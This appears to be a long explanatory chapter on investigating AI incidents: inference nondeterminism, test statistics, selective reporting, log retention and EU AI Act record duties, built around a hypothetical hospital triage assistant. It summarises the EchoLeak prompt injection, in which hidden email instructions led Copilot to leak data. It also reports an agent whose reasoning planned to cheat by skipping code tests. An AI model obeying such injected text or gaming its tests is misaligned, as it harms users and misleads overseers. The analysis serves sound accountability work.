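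Earlier requests can change a model's answer even when the server handles requests one at a time. Servers save intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this reuse on 80 multi-step tasks at temperature zero with a fixed seed. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched token for token in all ten set-ups. With reuse switched on, one model's output differed from its output without reuse in 37.4% of tasks, or 82.5% when its parameters were rounded to four bits. The saved results are not part of the request, so a complete copy of what the patient typed may not be enough to reproduce the answer.

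Moving the model to other hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips could change a model's answers, especially when it reasons at length before answering.

Tools add variation from outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't keep a web page unchanged or stop a database from timing out. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice when a limit on requests blocks the lookup. If the triage assistant's search of its medicines database failed on 10 March, a rerun in which the search succeeds tests a different situation. The investigator should give the model the recorded tool results instead of letting it search again.

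### A thousand answers at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab published a measurement of this variation in September 2025. Its researchers gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens of each answer. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992 giving the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so comparing texts word for word can make a model's behaviour look less consistent than it is. In a triage conversation, though, the answers might diverge between "today" and "tomorrow", which would change the advice.

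The researchers then rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that each request's additions happen in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. They measured the slowdown on a smaller model, which normally took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better one took 42, about 60% longer than normal. They had made little effort to optimise the code.

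### Deterministic serving in 2026

Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can now get repeatable answers. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models, have deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode, which builds on Thinking Machines Lab's work. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's mode is off by default and still in beta, but it works with many popular open models. vLLM's mode also works at temperatures above zero if the user fixes the seed.

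Deterministic modes can be slow. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as its standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that on a shared server, a single request for deterministic output can also slow down every other request in its batch. In one test, the server's output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why people mostly used deterministic modes for debugging and verification at the start of 2026.

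The slowdown from making output deterministic shrank quickly during the year. In August, *CoRun* (2026) reported deterministic output with 15% to 324% more throughput than the earlier approach. In November, Xin and colleagues cut the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the standard time by holding constant only the software choices that depend on the batch. If commercial services adopt methods like these, speed will no longer be much of a reason to refuse a hospital that wants repeatable answers. The supplier will still have to control more than the arithmetic. *Vosti* (2026) argues that the software that schedules requests and reuses saved results can also change the output.

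Customers who rent a model get weaker promises of repeatability. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes answers at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic" and offers only a "best effort" to repeat an answer when the customer fixes the seed. OpenAI gave a similar warning when it introduced a seed setting in 2023. Microsoft offers the same setting and warns that answers may vary even when the seed and the identifier for the system's set-up both match. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, points out that OpenAI has since marked the setting as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

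Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave the temperature out of their requests, so an investigator can't plan on a rerun at temperature zero. Claude Fable 5.2 also reasons before it answers, and according to the guide, its saved reasoning works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If an outside investigator sends the hospital's stored conversation from an unlinked account, Anthropic's system removes the earlier reasoning and processes the request as usual. The investigator will get an answer but may not realise that the earlier reasoning was missing, unless they have asked for a list of what was dropped.

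### Three claims a rerun might support

People who rerun a model after an accident may be trying to support any of these claims:

1. The assistant could have given this advice.
2. It gave advice like this at a certain rate.
3. The approvers should have seen it.

One dangerous answer is enough to show that the assistant could have given the advice, as long as the rerun uses the input and configuration of 10 March 2030, including the temperature setting. If the assistant normally ran at a temperature of 1, a rerun at zero picks only the most likely token at each step and shows very little about the other answers the assistant could have given.

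Showing that a model could have given the advice is only weak evidence that it did. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being next unless the decoder rules out the unlikely ones, so with enough attempts a model could produce almost any text. An investigator who needed 50,000 attempts should report that number along with the result. Failing to reproduce the advice also doesn't show that the patient invented it. If the assistant gives the advice once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 reruns will miss it about 90% of the time. This kind of rerun is mainly useful when the conversation log is missing or somebody disputes it, since a reliable log already shows what the assistant said.

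To estimate how often the model fails, the investigator has to run it many times, count every run, and use a definition of failure written down before the runs began. "Rest at home" and "there is no need to see anyone tonight" may be the same dangerous advice to a patient with chest pain. Clinicians should grade the answers without knowing what happened to the patient. Deterministic serving helps only if the investigator changes the seed for each run, because 200 identical answers from the same seed count as one observation.

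Rates may be easier to reproduce than individual answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* compared mathematics results with and without the reuse of saved work, and found that some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the hardware or batch size could affect the accuracy of reasoning models. The investigator should therefore record the hardware and ideally repeat part of the test on a second machine.

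Rerunning one conversation measures the failure rate for that conversation, not for all conversations. Suppose the investigator runs the patient's conversation 200 times and gets dangerous advice in 40 of the runs, a failure rate of 20%. If only one conversation in 1,000 is like it and the assistant handles the rest safely, the rate across all conversations is 0.02%. A test of 300 typical conversations would then have only about a 6% chance of finding the problem.

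This is why even a high failure rate on the patient's own words does not show that the approvers should have found the fault. They didn't have those words, which is easy to forget in hindsight. To show that they should have found it, a reviewer needs evidence that the version approved on 5 February 2029 had the same fault, and that a test the hospital could reasonably have run would probably have revealed it. The reviewer also needs a standard for what was reasonable at the time, such as the hospital's own rules or the usual practice of similar hospitals.

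A rerun can help show what a reasonable test would have found. The investigator could ask several clinicians who know nothing about the accident to write 300 test conversations each, then run every set on the approved version. If the fault appears in nearly all of the sets, the hospital's test was unusually weak or missed the fault by an unlikely chance. If it appears in only one set out of 20, it is hard to blame the committee for missing it.

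### What 300 clean conversations show

The committee did have 300 clean conversations as evidence. If the assistant fails at rate *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance that all 300 are clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual upper limit on *p* is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.99%, or about 1%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials.

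This 95% upper bound means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a clean result would happen at most about 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on how safe the assistant seemed before the test.

A rate below 1% can still be far too high for an emergency department. Suppose the assistant advised 40 patients a day between its approval and the accident, for a total of about 16,000 conversations.

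| True rate of dangerous advice | Chance of no failures in 300 tests | Expected dangerous answers in 16,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 160 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 16 |
| 0.01% | 97% | about 2 |

If the true failure rate were 0.5%, the hospital would have had about a 22% chance of seeing no failures in the test and then giving dangerous advice to about 80 patients. The committee could have reduced this risk with a longer test. It would have needed about 3,000 conversations without a failure to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%. That is a lot for clinicians to grade, but not absurd for a product that will advise 16,000 people.

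These figures assume that the conversations are independent. If the testers wrote 30 prompts and ran each one ten times, the 300 conversations cover only 30 situations. In the extreme case, where the assistant always fails on some prompts and never on the rest, the repeats add no information and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 9.5%. An investigator therefore needs to see the prompts as well as the total number of conversations.

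The figures also depend on the test conversations resembling real ones. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients take a particular medicine, and the assistant gives dangerous advice to 10% of them and to nobody else. The overall failure rate is 0.5%, and a representative test would find no failures 22% of the time. If only 1% of the test conversations involve the medicine, the failure rate in the test falls to 0.1% and the chance of finding no failures rises to 74%. If no test conversations involve it, the test is certain to find no failures. The 1% upper bound is still correct in both cases, but it applies to patients like the ones the testers imagined.

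Even a representative test would include only about 15 patients on the medicine. If all 15 conversations went well, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 18%. If the hospital had reason to worry about those patients, it needed to deliberately test many more of them.

Tests can also underestimate how well the assistant handles real prompts, because testers who are trying to break a system write harder cases than most patients would. A clean result from them is therefore stronger evidence than the same result from ordinary conversations. I expect overestimates to be more common, though.

 

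Staff at a desk tend to describe symptoms in full sentences and in a sensible order, while a frightened patient with a phone may leave out the most important symptom.

### Why every test run belongs in the log

Because results vary by chance, people can also rerun a test and pick the result they want. Suppose a supplier's rule is that a model passes if it gives at most two bad answers in 100 test conversations. A model that gives bad answers 5% of the time should not pass, but it will pass by luck about 12% of the time. If the team runs the test three times and reports the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 31%, and with ten runs it rises to about 72%.

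This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. A report that the model gave two bad answers in 100 conversations would be true, but an approver reading it could not know about the other attempts. If the team had combined all three attempts and allowed the same failure rate, six in 300, the model would have passed less than 1% of the time. Reporting all the additional runs makes the evidence much stronger, but the evidence becomes much weaker when the team reports only the best one.

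The same problem could affect the triage assistant's clean result. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, one set of 300 conversations has a 22% chance of containing no failures. With three sets, the chance that at least one contains no failures is about 53%. The investigator should therefore ask how many times anyone ran the test before 5 February 2029, and whether the committee asked the same question.

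Teams often have good reasons to repeat a test. A server may crash halfway through, or an engineer may find a mistake in the grading script. The log should still include every run, with its version, settings, prompts, outputs and score, and the reason for setting any run aside. A reason such as "the grader was too strict" is much more convincing if the team recorded it before seeing the score than if it appears only after a failure.

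Developers may also change the model between attempts, which makes a later pass look like the result of an improvement, though it could also be luck. If a team tests ten versions that all fail 5% of the time, there is still a 72% chance that at least one will pass. Testing the chosen version again on new prompts would help to separate a real improvement from luck.

If the log looks incomplete, the investigator can compare it with records that the testers had less reason to edit. Gaps in the numbering of test runs suggest that some runs are missing from the log, as does a bill from the model's supplier for three times as much text as the reported test could have produced.

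### If nobody can regenerate the outputs

Someone might object that reconstruction is pointless because rerunning the model can't recover what the approvers saw. The same model can give 80 different answers to one prompt, and the supplier may have retired it.

The approvers based their decision on 300 particular conversations, or on somebody's summary of them, not on everything the assistant might have written. The hospital can keep a record of those conversations, like the minutes of a meeting, even if no one can ever produce them again. As text, they would take up a few megabytes. EU rules for the most capable models already call for samples of such outputs.

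The reasons people drew from the outputs also need to be kept, because rerunning the model couldn't recover them, even if it were deterministic. Suppose that in one transcript the assistant tells a patient with a severe headache to wait an hour, and a clinician's note beside it reads "acceptable, nurse will see within 20 minutes". The note shows that the clinician noticed the risk and relied on the nurse.

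The objection is stronger when it concerns the cause of the patient's harm. If the log is missing and the assistant gives dangerous advice in 3% of reruns, the investigator may never know whether it gave such advice on 10 March. A court or a hospital may have to decide by weighing the other evidence.

Reruns can also help when the original transcripts are lost. Suppose the file contains the 300 prompts and the words "no dangerous advice", and the supplier can still run the approved version. The investigator runs each prompt ten times, and clinicians find dangerous advice in 40 of the 3,000 answers. At that rate, a single pass through the 300 prompts had only about a 2% chance of producing no dangerous advice. The testers may have been very lucky, but the investigator should find out who graded the original answers, which version they came from, and whether there were earlier runs that nobody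 put in the file.

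## Missing prompts and incomplete logs

A hospital can save every word its patients type and still be missing most of what the model read. Suppose the triage assistant's log for 10 March 2030 contains a patient's question, "Can I take ibuprofen for my knee?", and a reply that this is fine with food. The advice is ordinary for most adults, but this patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and adding ibuprofen makes serious bleeding more likely. The patient didn't mention warfarin that day, so these two lines don't show whether the assistant had that information.

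### What the model received

Before each answer, software assembles one long text for the model to read. The user's latest message may be a small part of it.

| Part of the input | Example from the triage assistant |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The supplier's standing instructions, with any that the hospital added |
| User message | The question about ibuprofen |
| Earlier turns | The patient's remark, ten minutes before, that the knee swelled up after a fall |
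| Stored memory | A note from a visit in January that the patient takes warfarin |
| Retrieved documents | The hospital's leaflet on painkillers, as it stood that day |
| Tool results | The medicines database's list of interactions, or an error message |

The same question and reply could come from at least three different failures. The note about warfarin may have been in the input, but the model failed to use it. The software that searches stored notes may have failed to find the note, so it never reached the model. Or the medicines database may have timed out and the software passed on an empty list, which looks the same as a finding of no interactions.

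These failures have different implications for the approval. If the model overlooks notes it has been given, the hospital's 300 test conversations could have revealed it, provided some of the imagined patients took warfarin. The timeout problem would not have appeared if the database worked throughout the test. If the supplier added stored notes in autumn 2029, the committee never approved an assistant with that feature.

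Consumer chatbots can add even more to a prompt that the user doesn't see. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that a chat that stays out of the user's history can still draw on saved memories, custom instructions and plugins. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists connected apps, the web page open in the browser and the device's general location among the information Gemini collects. The model may therefore receive quite different inputs from two people who type the same words.

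Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and any second model that checks the first one's answers. Each entry needs a time, an anonymised user and session identifier, and the component's version. Sidhu and colleagues add the configuration settings and a dated record of later changes and deployment approvals. The log should contain the text of retrieved documents rather than just links, because the hospital may have changed the painkiller leaflet since it was retrieved.

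Even a thorough log has gaps. If an agent works through a web browser, its log may consist of screenshots of the pages it visited. Ezell and colleagues point out that the screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data policy in an earlier session.

### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues' framework links each kind of cause to the records that could confirm it or rule it out. It borrows from aviation, where accident investigators trace a chain from an organisation's practices to the final mistake. In the AI version, system and contextual factors lead to "cognitive errors". The term describes visible flaws in behaviour and doesn't assume that the model thinks like a person.

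| Group of causes | What it includes | Records aimed at this group |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, training methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that assembles inputs and connects the model to its tools) | System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, a broken or over-powerful tool, missing or false information | User's prompts, outside information the model read, records about the tools |
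| Cognitive errors | Failing to notice something, to understand it, to choose well or to carry out the choice | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

The records also fall into three groups: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Some records, including the model's responses, its written reasoning and the log's timestamps, help with every group of causes. Configuration details and access to the model also help with every group, mainly because they let an investigator re-create the incident. But a user's prompts appear in the scheme only as evidence about context.

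That is a little too strict, because evidence about context is often needed to identify a cognitive error. For example, nobody can say that the assistant overlooked the warfarin note without first establishing that the note was in its input. The categories also overlap, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. The framework works best as a list of things to request. It is a proposal, and its only worked example relies on public information.

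EchoLeak is a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs showed that an attacker could get Copilot to reveal confidential data by sending an email containing hidden instructions. The user didn't have to do anything, so a log of the user's own words would have contained no trace of the attack.

Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues used the public advisories to identify a plausible cause in each group: Copilot's scaffolding failed to catch the malicious input or the harmful output, the attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read, and the model followed the instructions. But the design and limits of the scaffolding are not public, and it is unclear which other emails would have worked. Ezell and colleagues also could not tell whether the model mistook the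 hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as something else and complied anyway.

To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning, plus the change logs for Copilot's defences. The change logs matter most for understanding the approval, because they could show whether Microsoft released Copilot with a defence that this email got past or with no defence against this kind of attack. Releasing it with no defence would be much harder to excuse, and the public record doesn't show which happened.

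### Why nobody kept the prompt

Prompts are probably missing most often because the retention period ran out. In late 2026, suppliers' terms differ between products sold to developers and those for the public. OpenAI normally keeps prompts and responses from its API for up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. *Covered Models* lists those models, which include Claude Fable 5.2. For chatbots, the main terms are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, as it stood in early 2026, gives the retention period for the Gemini API.

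| Service | Usual period for prompts and answers | Notable exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | None for approved zero-retention customers; some features store content until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic API | None by default; 30 days for Covered Models | Up to two years if safety systems flag the content |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | |
| OpenAI ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days for temporary chats |
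| Anthropic Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to two years for flagged chats; five years for chats sent as feedback |
| Google Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user changes it | 72 hours for temporary chats; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read |

None of the API retention periods is long enough for the triage case, because the hospital received the complaint 255 days after the harm. A 30-day log of the triage conversation would have disappeared by 9 April 2030, and a 55-day log by 4 May. If the hospital kept its test conversations only in a 30-day log, it lost them in early March 2029, a year before the patient was harmed.

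The supplier keeps content longer if its safety systems flag it for misuse. A patient who asks about ibuprofen hasn't broken any rules, so those systems probably won't flag the conversation, however bad the advice.

Retention terms can be confusing. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes automatic deletion of API content within 30 days, while the company's developer documentation describes no retention by default. Both can be true, since content that Anthropic never stores is also gone within 30 days, but only the first suggests that a log once existed. An investigator should ask the supplier what it stored for that customer on that date. Laws can also require longer retention, and a court order can interrupt deletion, as OpenAI told ChatGPT users during its dispute with The New York Times.

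Some organisations negotiate zero data retention, under which the supplier stores no prompts or answers after it responds. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the change was made because some attacks, such as sending hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, become visible only across many requests. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a way to look for such patterns without itself keeping customers' data.

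OpenAI and Anthropic now have arrangements that put the logs in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of activity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that sends warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic has also temporarily let eligible customers use Fable 5.2 with zero retention for internal applications, so the name of the model doesn't prove that a 30-day log existed.

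This mostly affects whom an investigator needs to ask for the logs. The "customer" in these contracts is whoever buys access to the model. In the triage case, that may be the assistant's supplier rather than the hospital, so all the logs could be in the supplier's cloud account, with none at the hospital.

Some logs are incomplete because the supplier keeps only a sample of conversations. Under one of its arrangements, OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated safety review. A supplier that saves one conversation in 100 at random can estimate how often its assistant gives bad advice, but it has a 1% chance of having the conversation that preceded a particular complaint.

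Users delete conversations too, often for ordinary reasons such as privacy. ChatGPT's support staff can't restore a deleted chat. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat also removes the connected-app data it used, although files saved separately can remain.

Staff may also use tools their employer never approved. If a nurse pastes a patient's symptoms into a chatbot on a personal phone, the hospital has no log and may not know the conversation happened. The chat may still be in the nurse's account, so the investigator should ask for an export quickly and in a way that doesn't encourage the nurse to delete the chat.

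### When a model helped with the approval

Prompts can also be missing from the approval records. Suppose the hospital had a second language model, rather than clinicians, grade the 300 test conversations, and it found no dangerous advice. That result would be the committee's main evidence, but the grader's prompt may have influenced it as much as the triage assistant did. If the prompt told the grader to mark advice as dangerous only when it contradicted a national guideline, the result is much weaker evidence of safety than if the prompt covered any advice that could delay emergency care.

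To check the grading later, someone needs:

- the grader's version and settings
- its full instructions, including any sample grades
- the conversations exactly as it received them
- every grade and explanation, including those from discarded runs
- any grade that a person changed, with the reason

The hospital needs to save the original grades because the grader may give different ones on a second run. It also needs its own copies, because a supplier can close the service that stores them, as OpenAI planned to do in November 2026.

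Clinicians should also have checked some of the grades, and with only 300 conversations, reading every one would have been better. If the grader wrongly passed three conversations, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 42% chance of including any of them.

A model can also draft the risk report that goes to the committee. The prompt may then be one of the most revealing documents in the file, because the finished report would probably look much the same whether or not the sender had already made up their mind. "Write a justification for approving the triage assistant", sent four days before the meeting, suggests that they had, while "List the strongest reasons for and against" suggests that they were still undecided. Neither prompt proves what the committee thought.

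The model's draft may contain a good reason that nobody at the hospital had thought of. That reason helps explain why the committee approved the assistant only if the members read it and found it convincing. A long report that a person revised for two minutes is weak evidence of anyone's judgement, so the file should include the prompt, the documents the model received, its first draft and the history of later edits.

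The reasoning that many models write before their answer can show a lot about why a model gave a grade, but it isn't always reliable. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. They also cite research showing that such reasoning doesn't always match what produced the answer. Training can make this worse, because a developer who penalises a model for writing about cheating may teach it to hide the cheating.

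The grader's explanation might be that an answer "follows the guideline" when the answer's confident tone actually influenced the grade. A better check is to change the suspected influence and grade again. For example, the investigator could rewrite 20 of the assistant's answers in a hesitant tone, keeping the medical content the same, and run both versions through the grader several times. If the hesitant versions get lower grades, tone affected the grading, even if the explanations don't mention it. This test requires the same version of the grader, which the supplier may also have retired.

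### Substitutes for a lost prompt

If the prompt is gone, other records can recover part of it. From strongest to weakest as evidence of what the model received, they are roughly:

1. Logs on the customer's side
2. Exports and screenshots from the user
3. Request metadata, such as the time, the model's name and the length of the input
4. Billing records
5. People's recollections

A customer-side log comes first because software writes it automatically, before anyone knows the conversation will matter, and it can include the system prompt and tool results. It may also last much longer than the supplier's copy. Anthropic keeps the activity feed in its compliance service for six years, and by default stores transcripts of sessions run on employees' own machines for the same time. But its enterprise customers can set their own retention periods, as short as 30 days for chats, and Anthropic can't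 recover data once it has expired.

An export or screenshot shows what the user saw, which is often what a complaint is about, but it normally leaves out the system prompt and the documents the model retrieved. A full chat export is better than a screenshot, which can begin mid-conversation and is easy to edit. If a patient's screenshot and a customer-side log differ, the investigator should check that they come from the same session before suspecting anyone of dishonesty.

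Metadata doesn't include the text of a prompt, but it can help an investigator work out what the prompt contained. Suppose similar requests to the triage assistant that day averaged 6,000 input tokens, and the request about ibuprofen had 3,500. The patient's question was only about ten tokens long, so its length doesn't explain the difference. The lower count suggests that something usually included was missing, perhaps the stored notes or the reply from the medicines database. It could also mean that this patient had a short medical history, so the investigator should compare the request with others from the same patient.

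Safety scores are another kind of metadata. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero retention. On consumer plans, it can keep a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven, so a score can outlast the conversation. The score would show that a classifier flagged the chat, but not what anyone wrote. A chat without a flag may still contain terrible medical advice.

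Billing records usually contain only totals. OpenAI treats billing and usage statistics as separate from customers' content, so those statistics can remain after the prompts are gone. A bill might show that the hospital used a particular model in March 2030, but not what the patient asked.

Recollection is last because people who know about the harm tend to remember the conversation in light of it. But it may be the only source for the actual words, and other records can support it. If the patient remembers asking about a painkiller just after lunch, and the metadata shows a single request at 1:40 p.m., the metadata supports their account of when they asked, but their memory is still the only evidence of what the advice was.

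### The case against keeping everything

Logging everything and keeping it for years would fill these gaps but create a serious privacy risk. People tell a triage assistant about pregnancies, overdoses and injuries from violent partners. A single leak of a full archive could harm many more patients than better investigations would help. Some patients may also leave out important symptoms if they know the hospital keeps every word.

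Removing names only partly protects privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data meant to be anonymous. They advise organisations to collect as little data as possible and to avoid health data unless it is essential, but they accept that this can leave too little information to trace an incident.

Some regulated firms have objected to data retention, telling Anthropic that their rules limit who may see certain records and that they must notify customers and change contracts whenever a new company holds their data. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that mandatory retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

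Ezell and colleagues reply that organisations can vary what they share by reader and use. Ordinary incident reports would contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for the fuller version. Redaction works well for reports, but redacting the only copy is risky. Removing the patient's age and medicines to protect their identity also removes the best clue to why the advice was dangerous.

They also suggest keeping full logs for a limited period and extending it if an investigation becomes necessary. This works when people notice the harm quickly, but it would have failed in the triage case, where nobody had a reason to extend a 30-day period until more than seven months after it ended. They further propose keeping logs longer from the start for uses where failures are more likely or more severe, which would have helped. Their examples include agents that assist with financial decisions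 or have access to people's accounts, and advice to emergency patients surely qualifies too.

Limiting access reduces the danger of keeping logs for longer. By default, Anthropic employees can't read the conversations the company retains from Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as a safety flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. A hospital could apply similar rules to its triage logs and require two people to agree before anyone opens one.

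Storing logs with the customer answers much of the businesses' objection, but it leaves the evidence with an organisation that may be under investigation. The hospital could delete an embarrassing conversation or choose a short retention period. Sidhu and colleagues want logs kept in a form that reveals unauthorised changes. The hospital could also send a hash of each day's log to an outside body, which could detect later changes without seeing any patient's words.

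Privacy is a much weaker reason not to keep the evidence for the approval. The 300 test conversations were about imaginary patients, and the grader's instructions and the prompt used to generate the risk report needn't mention real ones. As long as the testers didn't copy from real medical records, the hospital can keep all of this while it uses the assistant and for several years afterwards, with very little risk to anyone's privacy.

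## What the EU AI Act requires companies to record and keep

If the hospital is in the European Union, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires it and its supplier to keep certain records for high-risk systems. These are systems whose use could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, and they include emergency patient triage. Under the Act, the supplier is the "provider" because it develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The hospital is the "deployer" because it uses the system professionally. A third company may have trained the underlying language model, and the Act has separate rules for providers of such general-purpose models.

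A customer can become a provider without meaning to. If the hospital had bought an ordinary chatbot and set it up for triage itself, it would have to keep all the records required of a provider. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help by supplying documentation, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

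Most of the record duties for high-risk systems have not started. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. A triage assistant may well fall into both groups. Either way, the duties would apply by the time the hospital approves it on 5 February 2029.

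If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that one lawful sale exempts later copies of the same design. So if the supplier sold its first copy of the assistant in November 2027, there may have been no duty to keep these records for a copy that a hospital bought in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but that is almost five months after the patient came to harm. Companies and regulators will probably also disagree about whether a new checkpoint or system prompt is a significant change. An investigator should therefore find out when the supplier first sold the system before accusing anyone of failing to keep a record. From here on, we assume that the triage assistant first went on sale and into use on 5 February 2029.

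The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). In late 2026, a company that releases a new general-purpose model must already document it, but a hospital that uses the model for triage has no duty under the Act to keep the logs.

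### What each article requires for high-risk systems

| Provision | Who keeps what | For how long | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider keeps technical documentation, including test reports | 10 years, under Article 18 | The evidence, and reasons for the design |
| Article 12 | The provider must build a system that can record events automatically | The system's lifetime | Operation only |
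| Article 17 | The provider keeps its written quality procedures and a statement of who is responsible for what | 10 years, under Article 18 | The rules that the supplier's staff should have followed |
| Article 18 | The provider also keeps its signed declaration of conformity and any decisions by outside assessors | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | Who took responsibility, and whether an outsider agreed |
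| Article 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls | An appropriate period, at least six months | Operation only |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer keeps the logs it controls | An appropriate period, at least six months | Operation only |

The technical documentation is the most useful of these records for explaining the provider's decision to release the system. Article 11 requires the provider to finish it before the system goes on the market, so the provider must have written the first version without knowing about the later harm. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the system's version and intended purpose, the known sources of risk, and the provider's test procedures and measures of accuracy. Small companies can use a simplified form.

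Annex IV also requires "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". An investigator can use the dates to establish which results existed before the release, and the signatures to identify people to interview. Because the requirement covers all test reports, a supplier that ran the same test ten times and kept only the report on the best run would be leaving out required documents. If a team never wrote a report on a bad run, the test logs should still show that the run took place.

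A signed test report still doesn't show that the people who approved the release read it. Annex IV also doesn't require a record of the release decision, the names of the people who made it, or any objections. It does require a record of decisions about trade-offs and the rationale behind "key design choices". The file might therefore explain why the supplier let the assistant answer questions about medicines without explaining why anyone thought it was ready for an emergency department.

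The risk management rules come closest to requiring a reason for release. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until it judges what remains to be acceptable, and Annex IV requires a detailed description of how it manages risk. A good description would state how often the provider expected the system to give dangerous advice and why it thought that rate was tolerable. But the Act doesn't clearly rule out a description that covers the procedure at length and gives the judgement itself a single sentence.

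The declaration of conformity is a short document in which the provider states that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must carry a date, a signature, and the signer's name and function. This formal sign-off is good evidence of who took responsibility for putting the assistant on sale, but not of what the signer knew. If the assistant is also a medical device that needed an outside assessment, there should also be a written decision from the assessor, who had less to gain from a sale.

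Article 17 of the Act (European Commission edition) requires a written quality management system that covers testing, record-keeping and the management of changes. The system must include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. An investigator can compare these written rules with what happened, and might find, for example, that the supplier's procedure required a senior doctor to review every change to the system prompt but no doctor reviewed the one in October 2029.

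Some suppliers will conclude that their product isn't high-risk, even though it appears to be on the list, because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. Article 6(4) requires them to document that assessment before release. This would be the first document to request when a supplier says the other duties never applied, since it records why the supplier decided to go without the usual safeguards.

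The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a system be able to log events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation, but it sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. It doesn't specifically require a triage log to include the patient's words, the notes that the software retrieved, or the assistant's answer. A log without them seems useless for spotting risks in a system that gives advice, but a supplier that recorded only times and error codes could also argue that it had complied.

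The duty to keep logs also covers only the logs a company controls, so a hospital and its supplier need not keep logs that exist only on each other's computers. If the supplier rents its model from another company, these articles don't oblige that company to keep anything for them, so it may still delete its logs after 30 days. However, the Act requires the supplier and the model's maker to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. An investigator who can't find a log should ask for that agreement, which may show who was supposed to have the log.

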